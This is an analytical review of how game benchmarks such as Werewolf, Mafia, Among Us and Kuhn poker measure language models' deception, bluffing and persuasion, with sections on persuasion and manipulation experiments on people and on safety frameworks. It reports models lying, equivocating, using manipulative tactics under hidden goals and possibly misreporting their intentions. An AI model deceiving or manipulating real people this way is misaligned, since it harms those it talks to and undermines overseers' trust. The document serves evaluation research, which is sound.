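Eight of the ten models also played 31,472 games of Werewolf, which is played mostly by talking. Each game has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the werewolves kill someone, the Seer can learn one player's role, and the Doctor can protect one player. By day, everyone discusses and votes on whom to banish. The village wins by banishing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the other remaining players in number.

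To avoid the problems of a single rating for games with roles, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues start from $v(m,r)$, the share of games that model *m* won in role *r*. The comparison between models A and B in that role is

$$u_A(r) = v(A,r) - v(B,r).$$

Suppose A wins 45% of its games as a werewolf and 60% as a villager, while B wins 35% and 58%. A leads by ten points as a werewolf and by two as a villager. The method treats the evaluation as a game with three players. Two of them choose models and try to get the larger win rate. The third chooses the role and scores $|u_A(r)|$, the size of the lead, so it prefers roles that separate the models, here the werewolf. The solution assigns probabilities to the match-ups so that none of the three players would gain by deviating, and spreads them over as many models and roles as possible. A model's rating is its average lead over match-ups drawn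 with these probabilities, and the method can show how much each role contributed to it.

Separating the roles makes this a clear improvement on the single Mafia rating discussed earlier. But each role's weight still depends on which models took part, because a role in which they all do equally well hardly counts.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second and did well both as werewolves and in the village roles. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, which the study attributes to weakness in both deduction and deceptive persuasion. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the role scores come from wins and losses, and a model can lose as a werewolf because it lies badly or because it forgets who is still alive. Similarly, the study suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly as the Seer because it shared its secret clumsily, but there could be another cause.

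### The best werewolf lost money at poker

If poker and Werewolf both measured a general ability to mislead others, models should rank similarly in the two games. The table ranks the eight models that played every game.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
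| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The Werewolf ranking has a correlation of 0.62 with the chess ranking, although deception is useless in chess, and only 0.21 with the poker ranking. With eight models, the 95% interval for the chess correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.92, so the difference could be due to chance. The lower poker correlation does fit the later ten-game results, in which poker also correlated only weakly with the other games.

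Gemini 3 Pro's betting explains much of its poor poker result. It raised with only 53% of its hands when first to act, folded to 44% of opponents' raises and hardly ever re-raised, which is far too cautious for two-player poker. It was the most successful werewolf but the player least willing to bet on weak hands. An evaluator with only the poker results might have concluded that it was bad at bluffing and so a low risk as a deceiver, the opposite of what the Werewolf results alone might suggest.

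Gemini 3 Pro's success in Werewolf is not clear evidence of a special talent for lying. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated what happens when one model replaces another on a team, and bringing in Gemini 3 Pro helped in all four roles. A model that was especially good at deception should stand out more as a werewolf than as a Doctor.

### Three ways for a werewolf to win

A werewolf can win by lying well, by being overlooked, or because the villagers are bad at finding werewolves. It can therefore win without lying well. For example, if the werewolves never speak and the village banishes a random player every day, the werewolves win about 77% of eight-player games (ignoring the Seer and the Doctor).

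The rules also affect who wins, even when the same model plays both sides. Before the main study, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of several sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games, mostly because the Seer could reveal its role at once and the Doctor could then protect it every night. Under the final rules, the Doctor cannot protect itself or protect the same player twice in a row, tied votes banish no one, and the order of speaking and voting rotates. With these changes, the village won 56.7% of games.

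Results from the game Mafia show how much weak villagers can contribute to the Mafia's wins. As one team in the *MINDGAMES* competition improved its system in several steps, its win rate in village roles rose from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as the Mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Win rates this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish a brilliant liar from an adequate one. Several teams even reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as the Mafia.

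Many games in that competition ended before anyone had much chance to deceive. Other players made the vast majority of the errors in the leading entries' Secret Mafia games. The winner of the division for small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's fatal error ended 61 of the 130. Games that broke off lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the ranking mainly as a measure of how well entries survived other players' failures. It proposes the same reading for any game in which more than about 30% of matches contain errors and the typical broken-off match ends before the halfway point.

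Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several measures closer to deception than the final result, such as how long a werewolf survives, but these barely separated the models. The key roles survived around 50% of the time for most models. This is partly because survival isn't the aim, and a werewolf may do well to sacrifice itself if this makes its partner look innocent. To tell the three routes to victory apart, researchers need to either run experiments that vary one role at a time or closely read what the players said.

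### Reading the transcripts

Milkowski notes that most earlier work measured deception by outcomes. One example is a "Deception Elo" for Among Us, a game in which impostors secretly kill crewmates who are trying to complete tasks. On that rating, reasoning models were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Milkowski instead classified what copies of Llama 3.2 said in the Among Us games mentioned earlier, using three categories from communication research:

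- *falsification*, such as claiming to have been in a room one never entered
- *concealment*, such as describing one's route but leaving out the killing
- *equivocation*, which is vague or evasive wording

The language model Gemini labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were unclassifiable.

To check the labels, Milkowski had two people code a sample of 50 statements. They agreed with each other on 73%, and Gemini agreed with the human coders on 86%. The 86% is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because the sample is small and one label is very common. Two coders who assigned labels at random in the proportions above would agree on about 84% of statements. The study also reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, but this is between repeated runs of Gemini. It shows that Gemini was consistent, which it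 could be even if it misapplied the category.

Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who usually have nothing to hide, so some of what the study counts as deception may be the ordinary vagueness of a small language model. The finding that outright lies were rare seems more reliable, since they are easier to recognise than equivocation.

The detailed results support the earlier point that deception rarely helped anyone win. Each additional falsification multiplied the estimated odds of winning by 0.82, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect, and equivocation had no effect. The number of impostors strongly affected the result. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski interprets as a response to suspicion. Game length could explain this equally well, because longer games have more meetings and therefore more equivocation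 and more ejections.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 6,464 statements from Among Us games between seven models and labels each speaker's role separately from whether the statement is true. A judge model with access to what the player knew assesses each statement twice, and the dataset keeps only statements on which both assessments agree. This guards against careless labels, but the same model makes both assessments and may repeat its mistakes.

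The separation matters because an impostor can say many true things, which are not evidence of lying. Honest players almost never lie, so to get enough examples, the researchers produced 1,616 crewmate lies by instructing models to state a specific falsehood. *Telling FIBS* also excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false, which make up nearly all the deception that Milkowski found. A model that misleads only by evasion would therefore count as a frequent deceiver in Milkowski's study, but its misleading statements would be excluded from *Telling FIBS*, so a deception rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the study defines deception.

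Neither kind of label shows whether anybody believed the statement. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, comes closer by collecting deception labels for each statement from both the speaker and the other players. If the speaker labels a statement deceptive and the listeners label it honest, the deception probably worked. An evaluator could count these cases whether or not the speaker's team won. However, the speaker's label may be wrong, since a model may misreport its intentions.

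Transcripts also leave out deception without words, such as when an impostor in Among Us stands at a machine and pretends to repair it. *Lies We Can See* (2026) rebuilt the game in Minecraft's three-dimensional world so that models can mislead each other through movement and action as well as in meetings. A model that said little and faked its tasks convincingly would look honest in a study of only its statements.

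Counting changed votes can overstate persuasion in Werewolf, because players often vote with the group. If a werewolf accuses an innocent player and three villagers switch their votes to that player, the speech may have persuaded them, or they may be following the others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that nearly all votes followed the eventual consensus, and they point out that a model may suspect the right player but vote for another to avoid attention. Their software stores a private explanation with every statement and vote, so researchers could compare whom a villager privately suspects before and after the accusation. This would help separate a change of mind from a wish to fit in.

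## Experiments that change one thing

When three villagers switch their votes after a werewolf's speech, the transcript doesn't show how they would have voted without it. Running the game again with the speech removed would show this. Changing one thing at a time can also test a skill score. A bluffing score should change when a model learns to bluff better or loses its chances to bluff, and stay the same when someone rewords the rules.

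### The same game in eight languages

In the cross-language study by Cheng and colleagues, two copies of a small open model played each other, and only the language of the game differed. The board symbols, card ranks and commands stayed the same, and native speakers checked the translations. Three such models played six TextArena games in eight languages, with 400 matches for every language pair and order of play, or 518,400 in total.

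If language didn't matter, both copies would win equally often. The table shows the gap in average winning margin between each model's best and worst languages. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.04.

| Game | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak (a board game) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
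| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Some of these gaps are large. A gap of 1.48 is the difference between winning 87% of matches and winning 13%. Qwen's gap in Nim corresponds to roughly six TrueSkill points, while the three leading models on TextArena in July 2025 were about two points apart. English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest.

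Kuhn poker has the smallest average gap, even though Qwen's bluffing rate varied widely by language. In English, Qwen bet 23% of its jacks and 95% of its kings. In Chinese it bet 45% of its jacks and the same 95% of its kings, so it bluffed more but played its best card just as reliably. In Hebrew it bet 44% of its jacks and 75% of its kings, which looks more like confused play than bold play. Counting only bluffs would give the Chinese and Hebrew versions nearly the same score.

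Part of the language effect arises while the model reasons. Gemma's worst language for tic-tac-toe was German, with a margin of −0.22. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to 0.20, close to the 0.25 it reached when it did both in English. In Kuhn poker, Gemma's gap between languages was too small to show a clear recovery.

A model may really play worse in Hebrew, so these differences aren't necessarily measurement errors. If so, a score from English matches is weak evidence of how well the model plays in Hebrew. The study tested only small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to language.

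### New wording and empty answers

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had two models play a bluffing game called Strategic Claim against copies of themselves, under three descriptions of the same rules. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns points, but an opponent who challenges a false claim gains four points and the bluffer loses four. The table shows how often the models bluffed with a secret number of 3 or less, based on about 100 decisions per cell.

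| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Story about claims and challenges | 8% | 59% |
| Academic description | 67% | 59% |
| Bare list of payoffs | 65% | 58% |

In equilibrium, a player with such a number bluffs two thirds of the time. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o-mini seems either almost unwilling to bluff or very close to this rate. The experiment doesn't show which difference between the prompts was responsible. Only the story used the word "bluff", with a worked example. Unlike the story, the other two versions displayed the range of legal claims in every round, which may have reminded the model that it could claim more. The payoffs were the same in all three versions, so a bluffing rate from one prompt can be badly misleading.

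Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter how models rank, as Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMO* when they had six models play Kuhn poker under five nearly equivalent prompts. A partial remedy is to optimise the prompt for each game by a fixed procedure. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), this reduced the variation between different starting prompts by 34% to 64% in games such as 2048.

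Other findings hold when the prompt is reworded. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between what models observe and what they come to believe about an opponent. The gap persisted in an extended Kuhn poker with larger bets, new card labels and reordered instructions, so the paper concluded that it was not an artefact of the prompt. However, the models favoured particular letters when the actions were called A and B. If betting is action A, some apparent bluffs may only reflect a preference for that letter.

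The output format caused even more trouble in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's own data. Their software allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, and some reasoning models used them all before answering. In Strategic Claim, the software silently replaced each empty answer with a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 decisions, so it appeared never to bluff.

The empty answers also distorted the other models' ratings. In Strategic Claim, those ratings rose by 43 to 176 points because the models were beating opponents that weren't really playing. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they fell by 116 to 144 points because the software recorded an empty answer as a betrayal. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their first release missed these problems and reported a strong trade-off between two of the measured skills, which the valid data can neither confirm nor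 rule out. Outsiders can't find such an error when a leaderboard publishes only ratings.

### One liar, one witness and one judge

An experiment can change only the player in one role, which should affect the results. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) does this with Mini-Mafia, a four-player game with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The game has one night, when the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the outcome depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

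Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with three numbers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d).$$

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If *v* is zero, the villager votes at random and the mafioso wins half the time, however well it lies.

Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations in which at least two roles went to the same model. The table shows how many games out of 100 each of four models won as the mafioso. In each column, the same model plays both the detective and the villager.

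| Mafioso | Grok 3 Mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 58 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15 | 23 | 43 | 57 | 48 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 8 | 14 | 49 | 47 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| **Average of all ten** | 9 | 16 | 35 | 42 | 49 |

The mafioso's win rate depended more on the opponents than on which model played the mafioso. The ten models' win rates as the mafioso, averaged over opponents, ranged from 20% to 40%, while the win rates against the five sets of opponents, averaged over mafiosi, ranged from 9% to 49%. Wins against Mistral 7B are also poor evidence of skill at lying, because the average win rate against it is what a mafioso would get against a villager who votes at random.

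Changing only the detective can have an even larger effect. With DeepSeek V3.1 in all three roles, the mafioso won 30 of 100 games. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detective and the other two roles unchanged, it won 83. In 70% of its games, Llama never revealed that it was the detective, so the mafioso often had no accusation to answer. An ordinary Mafia rating would credit the mafioso with these wins, but Costa and Vicente's formula attributes them to the detective's low *d*.

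The formula also predicts results for combinations left out when fitting it, with a mean squared error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for a simple baseline. Costa and Vicente say this baseline always predicts 50%, but their published win counts give an error of about 0.052 for that prediction and 0.031 for always predicting the overall win rate of 35%. The formula's error is therefore about three quarters lower than that of the stronger baseline. About 0.002 of the remaining error is unavoidable because of chance variation in 100 games, so three numbers per model describe this game well.

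Some results suggest that lying and detecting lies are separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4 had the third-most wins as the mafioso in the full version of the table but was the worst villager, judging correctly in only 50.6% of games. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, at 85.7%. Lying and telling the truth convincingly are harder to separate, because the models' rankings as mafioso and as detective correlate at about 0.68. This figure is rough because there are only ten models, but it suggests that *m* partly measures general persuasiveness.

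Putting a different model in the mafioso's role changes the player's fluency, memory and grasp of the rules as well as its skill at lying. Mini-Mafia therefore isolates performance in one role, which is an advance on a single rating, but it doesn't fully isolate skill at deception. The scores also depend on details that have little to do with deception. A mafioso that spoke last won 41% of its games, compared with 35% overall. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word prompt, the new deception scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the old ones.

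### Permission to lie and a channel for talking

A more direct test keeps the model the same and changes its opportunity to deceive. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compares bidding agents that have explicit permission to deceive with agents whose instructions don't mention deception. Permission raised GPT-5's "deception density" from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates stayed below 12%. In longer exchanges, the more successful models without extended reasoning won 66% of the time with permission and 80% without it. More deception didn't lead to more wins, but the agents already deceived a lot without explicit permission. Forbidding deception would be a better test of whether it helps at all.

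Adding or removing a chat channel has different effects in different games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gave some agents an honest persona and others a deceptive one. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players could stop cooperating with a partner who had cheated them, and deceivers died out of the population. In a public goods game, where everyone shares the benefit regardless of who contributed, talking helped the free-riders. A score based on results would therefore depend on which game the benchmark used, even if the agent's willingness to deceive stayed the same.

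Removing the chat channel prevents honest talk as well as lies. In a game about managing a shared resource, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that announcing plans helped agents preserve the resource but also let them mislead their neighbours. A model that does worse without chat may do so because it can no longer lie or because it can no longer coordinate.

### Poker practice and mathematics scores

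Training changes the model's skill while the game stays the same. If Kuhn poker mainly tests bluffing, training on it should improve play in other bluffing games and do little for mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play TextArena games against themselves. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained this way on Kuhn poker alone, with no mathematics problems. Its average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. Its score on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 61%. Adding tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game to the training raised the eight-test average only slightly more, to 44.5%.

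Some of this gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the required form. A base model has had no training in following instructions, and before practice this one won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than the 31.3% that random moves won. Models that already had such training gained much less from practising all three games, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gaining 2.0 points and a reasoning model from DeepSeek gaining 1.4. But format isn't the whole explanation, because practice against random opponents would teach the same format but didn't improve the results.

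Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned habits of reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics. A language model classified transcripts from late in training and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of games and 28% of mathematics solutions. This fits the analysis of Kuhn poker's equilibrium, in which a player can bluff correctly by calculation alone.

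The most informative results come from the game Truth and Deception, which, like Kuhn poker, has a bluffing tag in TextArena. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Practice | Kuhn poker | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 81.6% |
| Simple Negotiation | 16.8% | 82.8% |

Practising Kuhn poker raised the win rate in Truth and Deception by 32 points. Practising tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information or bluffing, raised it by 30. When the specialists played Truth and Deception against each other, the poker specialist did slightly worse than the tic-tac-toe specialist. If Kuhn poker and Truth and Deception, the two games tagged with bluffing, share a bluffing skill, practising poker hardly improved it.

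Even written advice transfers between games. Xie and colleagues left GPT-4o-mini's weights unchanged and gave it a prompt and notes distilled from earlier games. Notes from Kuhn poker raised its win rate in Kuhn poker from 39% to 57%, while notes from SimpleTak, a game with no hidden information, raised it to 65%. Each figure comes from about 50 matches, so the difference between the two sets of notes could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement from 39% to 65%.

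Later work also finds broad gains from playing games. *Stratagem* (2026) reports particularly strong improvements in competition mathematics, and *MARSHAL* reports improvements of up to 28.7% in games that the model hadn't practised. Given these broad gains, a better result in Kuhn poker after training is not good evidence of better bluffing. Kuhn poker may still involve bluffing, because a game can reward both bluffing and arithmetic.

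### Two games that differ only in whether bluffing pays

A stronger test would use pairs of games with the same rules, length and calculations, where bluffing helps the player in only one of them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) applies a similar idea to broken promises. When it measures how often a model lies for a particular kind of gain, it counts only situations where such a lie is possible, because no model can lie strategically in a game that gives it no opportunity to.

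A simple experiment compares two versions of Kuhn poker, one where the opponent can see the language model's card and one where it can't. The model always moves first and holds the jack. Its opponent is a program that calls every bet with the king, and calls with the queen only if it knows that the model has the jack. The prompts explain this rule and differ only in the sentence that says whether the program can see the model's card. The table shows the model's average result in chips.

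| Action with the jack | Card hidden | Card visible |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1 | −1 |
| Bet | −0.5 | −2 |

A good player bets when the card is hidden and checks when it is visible. The score is the betting rate when the card is hidden minus the rate when it is visible, so a perfect score is 100 percentage points. A model that always or never bets scores zero, and preferring the letter A or often breaking the format doesn't raise a model's score.

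This pair tests whether a model recognises a profitable bluff, which is far from deceiving someone in conversation. A pair based on Mini-Mafia could come closer. In both versions, another player accuses the model of being the mafioso, and the villager has the same information. In one version the accusation is true, so the model has to lie to save itself. In the other it is false, so the model can defend itself by telling the truth. A model that does equally well in both is persuasive, and having to lie doesn't make it less so. If it does much worse when guilty, it is either bad at lying or reluctant to lie.

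To judge a single model, an evaluator would need only 400 hands of each poker version, because the 95% margin of error would be at most seven percentage points. Using match results instead of betting rates would take more data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that distinguishing a 57% win rate from 50% takes at least 356 matches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point change between two versions of a game, an evaluator would need about 760 matches of each. The matches should also cover several wordings and languages, so that the score doesn't depend on one prompt.

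Testing whether bluffing is one skill shared across games takes many models as well as many matches. If the true correlation between the scores from two different pairs is 0.5, about 30 unrelated models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models. Showing that bluffing scores correlate at 0.6 with each other but only 0.3 with mathematics would take roughly 110 models. The TextArena analysis had 57, many of them related. The number of matches is feasible. With 30 models, three pairs and 400 matches of each version, the total is 72,000, about a seventh of the number in the cross-language study.

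A model that refuses to bluff would score zero in the poker pair, just like one that doesn't see the opportunity. The evaluator should therefore repeat the pair with a prompt that says bluffing is a normal part of the game. If the score rises sharply, the model was already able to bluff.

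## Tests outside the games and claims about danger

Comparing two games that differ only in whether bluffing helps a player win can show that a model bluffs when it is useful, but only against opponents who expect bluffing. Safety evaluators are more concerned about people who aren't playing a game, such as customers, voters or engineers who supervise the model. To find out whether game scores predict how well a model deceives or persuades such people, researchers have to test the same models both in and outside games and compare the results.

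### Two skills, each measured in two ways

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends on both the quality being measured and the method of measuring it. Scores on two poker variants may therefore agree simply because both games reward legal moves and good calculation. Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two qualities, each by at least two very different methods, and examining all the correlations together.

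In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty as measured by the word test. The ratings probably showed mostly whom the children liked.

For game benchmarks, the two qualities could be bluffing and persuasion. The outside test of persuasion could measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions, and the test of bluffing could be a negotiation in which the model has to hide a weak position from a person. The table shows invented correlations for two benchmarks.

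| Pair of measures | What they share | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing in games and bluffing outside | skill | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Persuasion in games and persuasion outside | skill | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bluffing in games and persuasion in games | method | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Bluffing outside and persuasion outside | method | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bluffing in games and persuasion outside | neither | 0.20 | 0.45 |
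| Persuasion in games and bluffing outside | neither | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Campbell and Fiske first require that measures of the same skill agree across methods, and both benchmarks meet this requirement. But benchmark B's bluffing score predicts persuasion outside the games as well as it predicts bluffing there. Its scores would look valid if its developers published only the first two rows. General strength alone could produce all four of its correlations of 0.45, for example if the game scores had a loading of 0.75 on general strength and the outside tests had a loading of 0.60.

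Measures of the same skill by different methods should also correlate more strongly than measures that share neither skill nor method. Campbell and Fiske call this requirement almost too obvious to state, yet they found that many published tests failed it. A stricter requirement is that these correlations also exceed those between measures of different skills by the same method. Benchmark A meets both requirements and Benchmark B meets neither. A final requirement is that the skills relate to each other in the same way under every method, but this is informative only with three or more skills.

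A test of social intelligence failed in the same way as benchmark B. Campbell and Fiske rearranged R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data on three parts of that test and three parts of a test of mental alertness. On average, the social parts correlated 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with the alertness parts that used a different method. The results gave no reason to think that the test measured anything separate from general intelligence. Game Arena's social score could fail for the same reason.

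### A workplace game and three established tests

A French study of a game for people illustrates the first part of this work. In *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources*, Boutrouille, Fichet and Dinet examined Yuzu, a space-station game that employers can use to assess staff. In late 2024, 39 adults played three parts of the game and took an established test for each part. About half played the game first, and the rest took the tests first.

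| Skill | In the game | Established test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | Questions from the station's doctor | Questionnaire | Correlation of 0.89 |
| Decisions under uncertainty | Choosing where to collect meteorite samples | Iowa Gambling Task, a card game | Average scores equivalent |
| Teamwork | Choosing what to say in an emergency | Questionnaire | Correlations of −0.07, 0.08 and 0.13 on three dimensions |

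The listening result is weaker evidence than it looks because both versions ask people to describe themselves, which makes the methods nearly the same, as Boutrouille and colleagues acknowledge. Campbell and Fiske would place such agreement closer to reliability than to validity. The result for decisions has a different weakness. Its equivalence test compares group averages, which can match even if different people do well on each test.

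Scores on the teamwork part, which was most like a social game for language models, didn't correlate with scores on the established test. Most players chose cooperative replies, so their teamwork scores hardly differed. The emergency may have made cooperation look like the only sensible choice. A game for language models could have the same problem if their training leads nearly all of them to pick the friendliest option. The study could also easily have missed a modest correlation, because only 35 people had usable teamwork data.

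Two of the three authors work for the company that makes Yuzu, so it is somewhat reassuring that they openly reported the teamwork failure. They conclude that each part of a game needs its own evidence. They set out to test only whether measures of the same skill agree, so an evaluator who copied the study for a bluffing score would have to add the lower rows of the table above.

### How far language models change people's minds

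The best tests of persuasion outside the games measure how much people's opinions change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the model's arguments.

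In the third experiment, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1, although both are probably much larger than GPT-4o. An older version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 points. These differences come partly from *post-training*, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled people. It analysed 18,978 conversations and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. In a separate test with real money, Claude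 Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months later, when the models' effect was down to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The models wrote 294 words per reply on average and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A game that limits players to a sentence or two per turn would therefore miss most of what made these models persuasive. A high score in such a game could reflect a different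 skill, such as choosing whom to accuse.

Tests of persuasion outside the games may also give conflicting results. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people for their opinions on a petition and then gave them the chance to sign it for real. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on opinions and on signing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

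With 15 combinations, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is possible. Even so, anyone who presents a benchmark as a measure of persuasion should specify whether they mean changing opinions or changing behaviour, and then compare its scores with results from a test of the same kind.

None of these experiments were designed to validate a game score, and they include too few recent models to do it well. The comparison with human experts used six models. With six, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly good game score would probably not reach that threshold.

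### Manipulating and lying

Most persuasion in these experiments was open argument. Safety evaluators worry more about *manipulation*, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. Their team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements.

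Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and a control group read cards that favoured one side. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet both versions changed people's minds about equally often, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change.

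A model that makes more manipulative statements in games therefore isn't necessarily better at manipulating people. The model also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so simulated conversations alone would have been misleading. The same problem may also apply to game benchmarks, where most opponents are language models.

The results also varied by topic, with the model most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. When it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most successful werewolf in Game Arena, and it isn't clear which of these results a Werewolf score should predict.

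xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from a version of the MASK test for lying. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, separately asks what it believes, and checks whether its statements contradict that belief. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for the earlier Grok 4. Unlike labels in game transcripts, this method doesn't count an honest mistake as a lie.

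The MASK score counts a lie only if the model states its belief consistently when the tester asks for it separately, so models with the same score can differ in how readily they lie. Suppose model A has consistent beliefs on 90% of questions and contradicts a third of them, while model B has consistent beliefs on 60% and contradicts half. Both score 30%, although B is more likely to lie when it has a clear belief.

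More importantly, MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, whether or not anyone believes it. The opinion experiments measure success with people, but mostly through argument. A bluffing score needs an outside test in which the model tries to make a person believe something false and the experimenter measures whether the person does. Experiments in which language models talk people into conspiracy theories, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the study of human experts, come closer to this. For ethical reasons, experimenters would have to use harmless falsehoods and tell participants the truth afterwards.

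### What safety frameworks ask for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and how they test for them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

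Winning at Werewolf or poker is weak evidence for every part of this definition. The game is only a proxy for a high-stakes context, a vote or a fold is only a proxy for a belief, and neither game involves large-scale harm. The experiments with people fit the definition much more closely, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes them as the basis for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation.

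The EU's AI Act similarly prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm, according to Akbulut and colleagues. To show that a model complies with such a rule, a developer would need evidence about how the model affects people.

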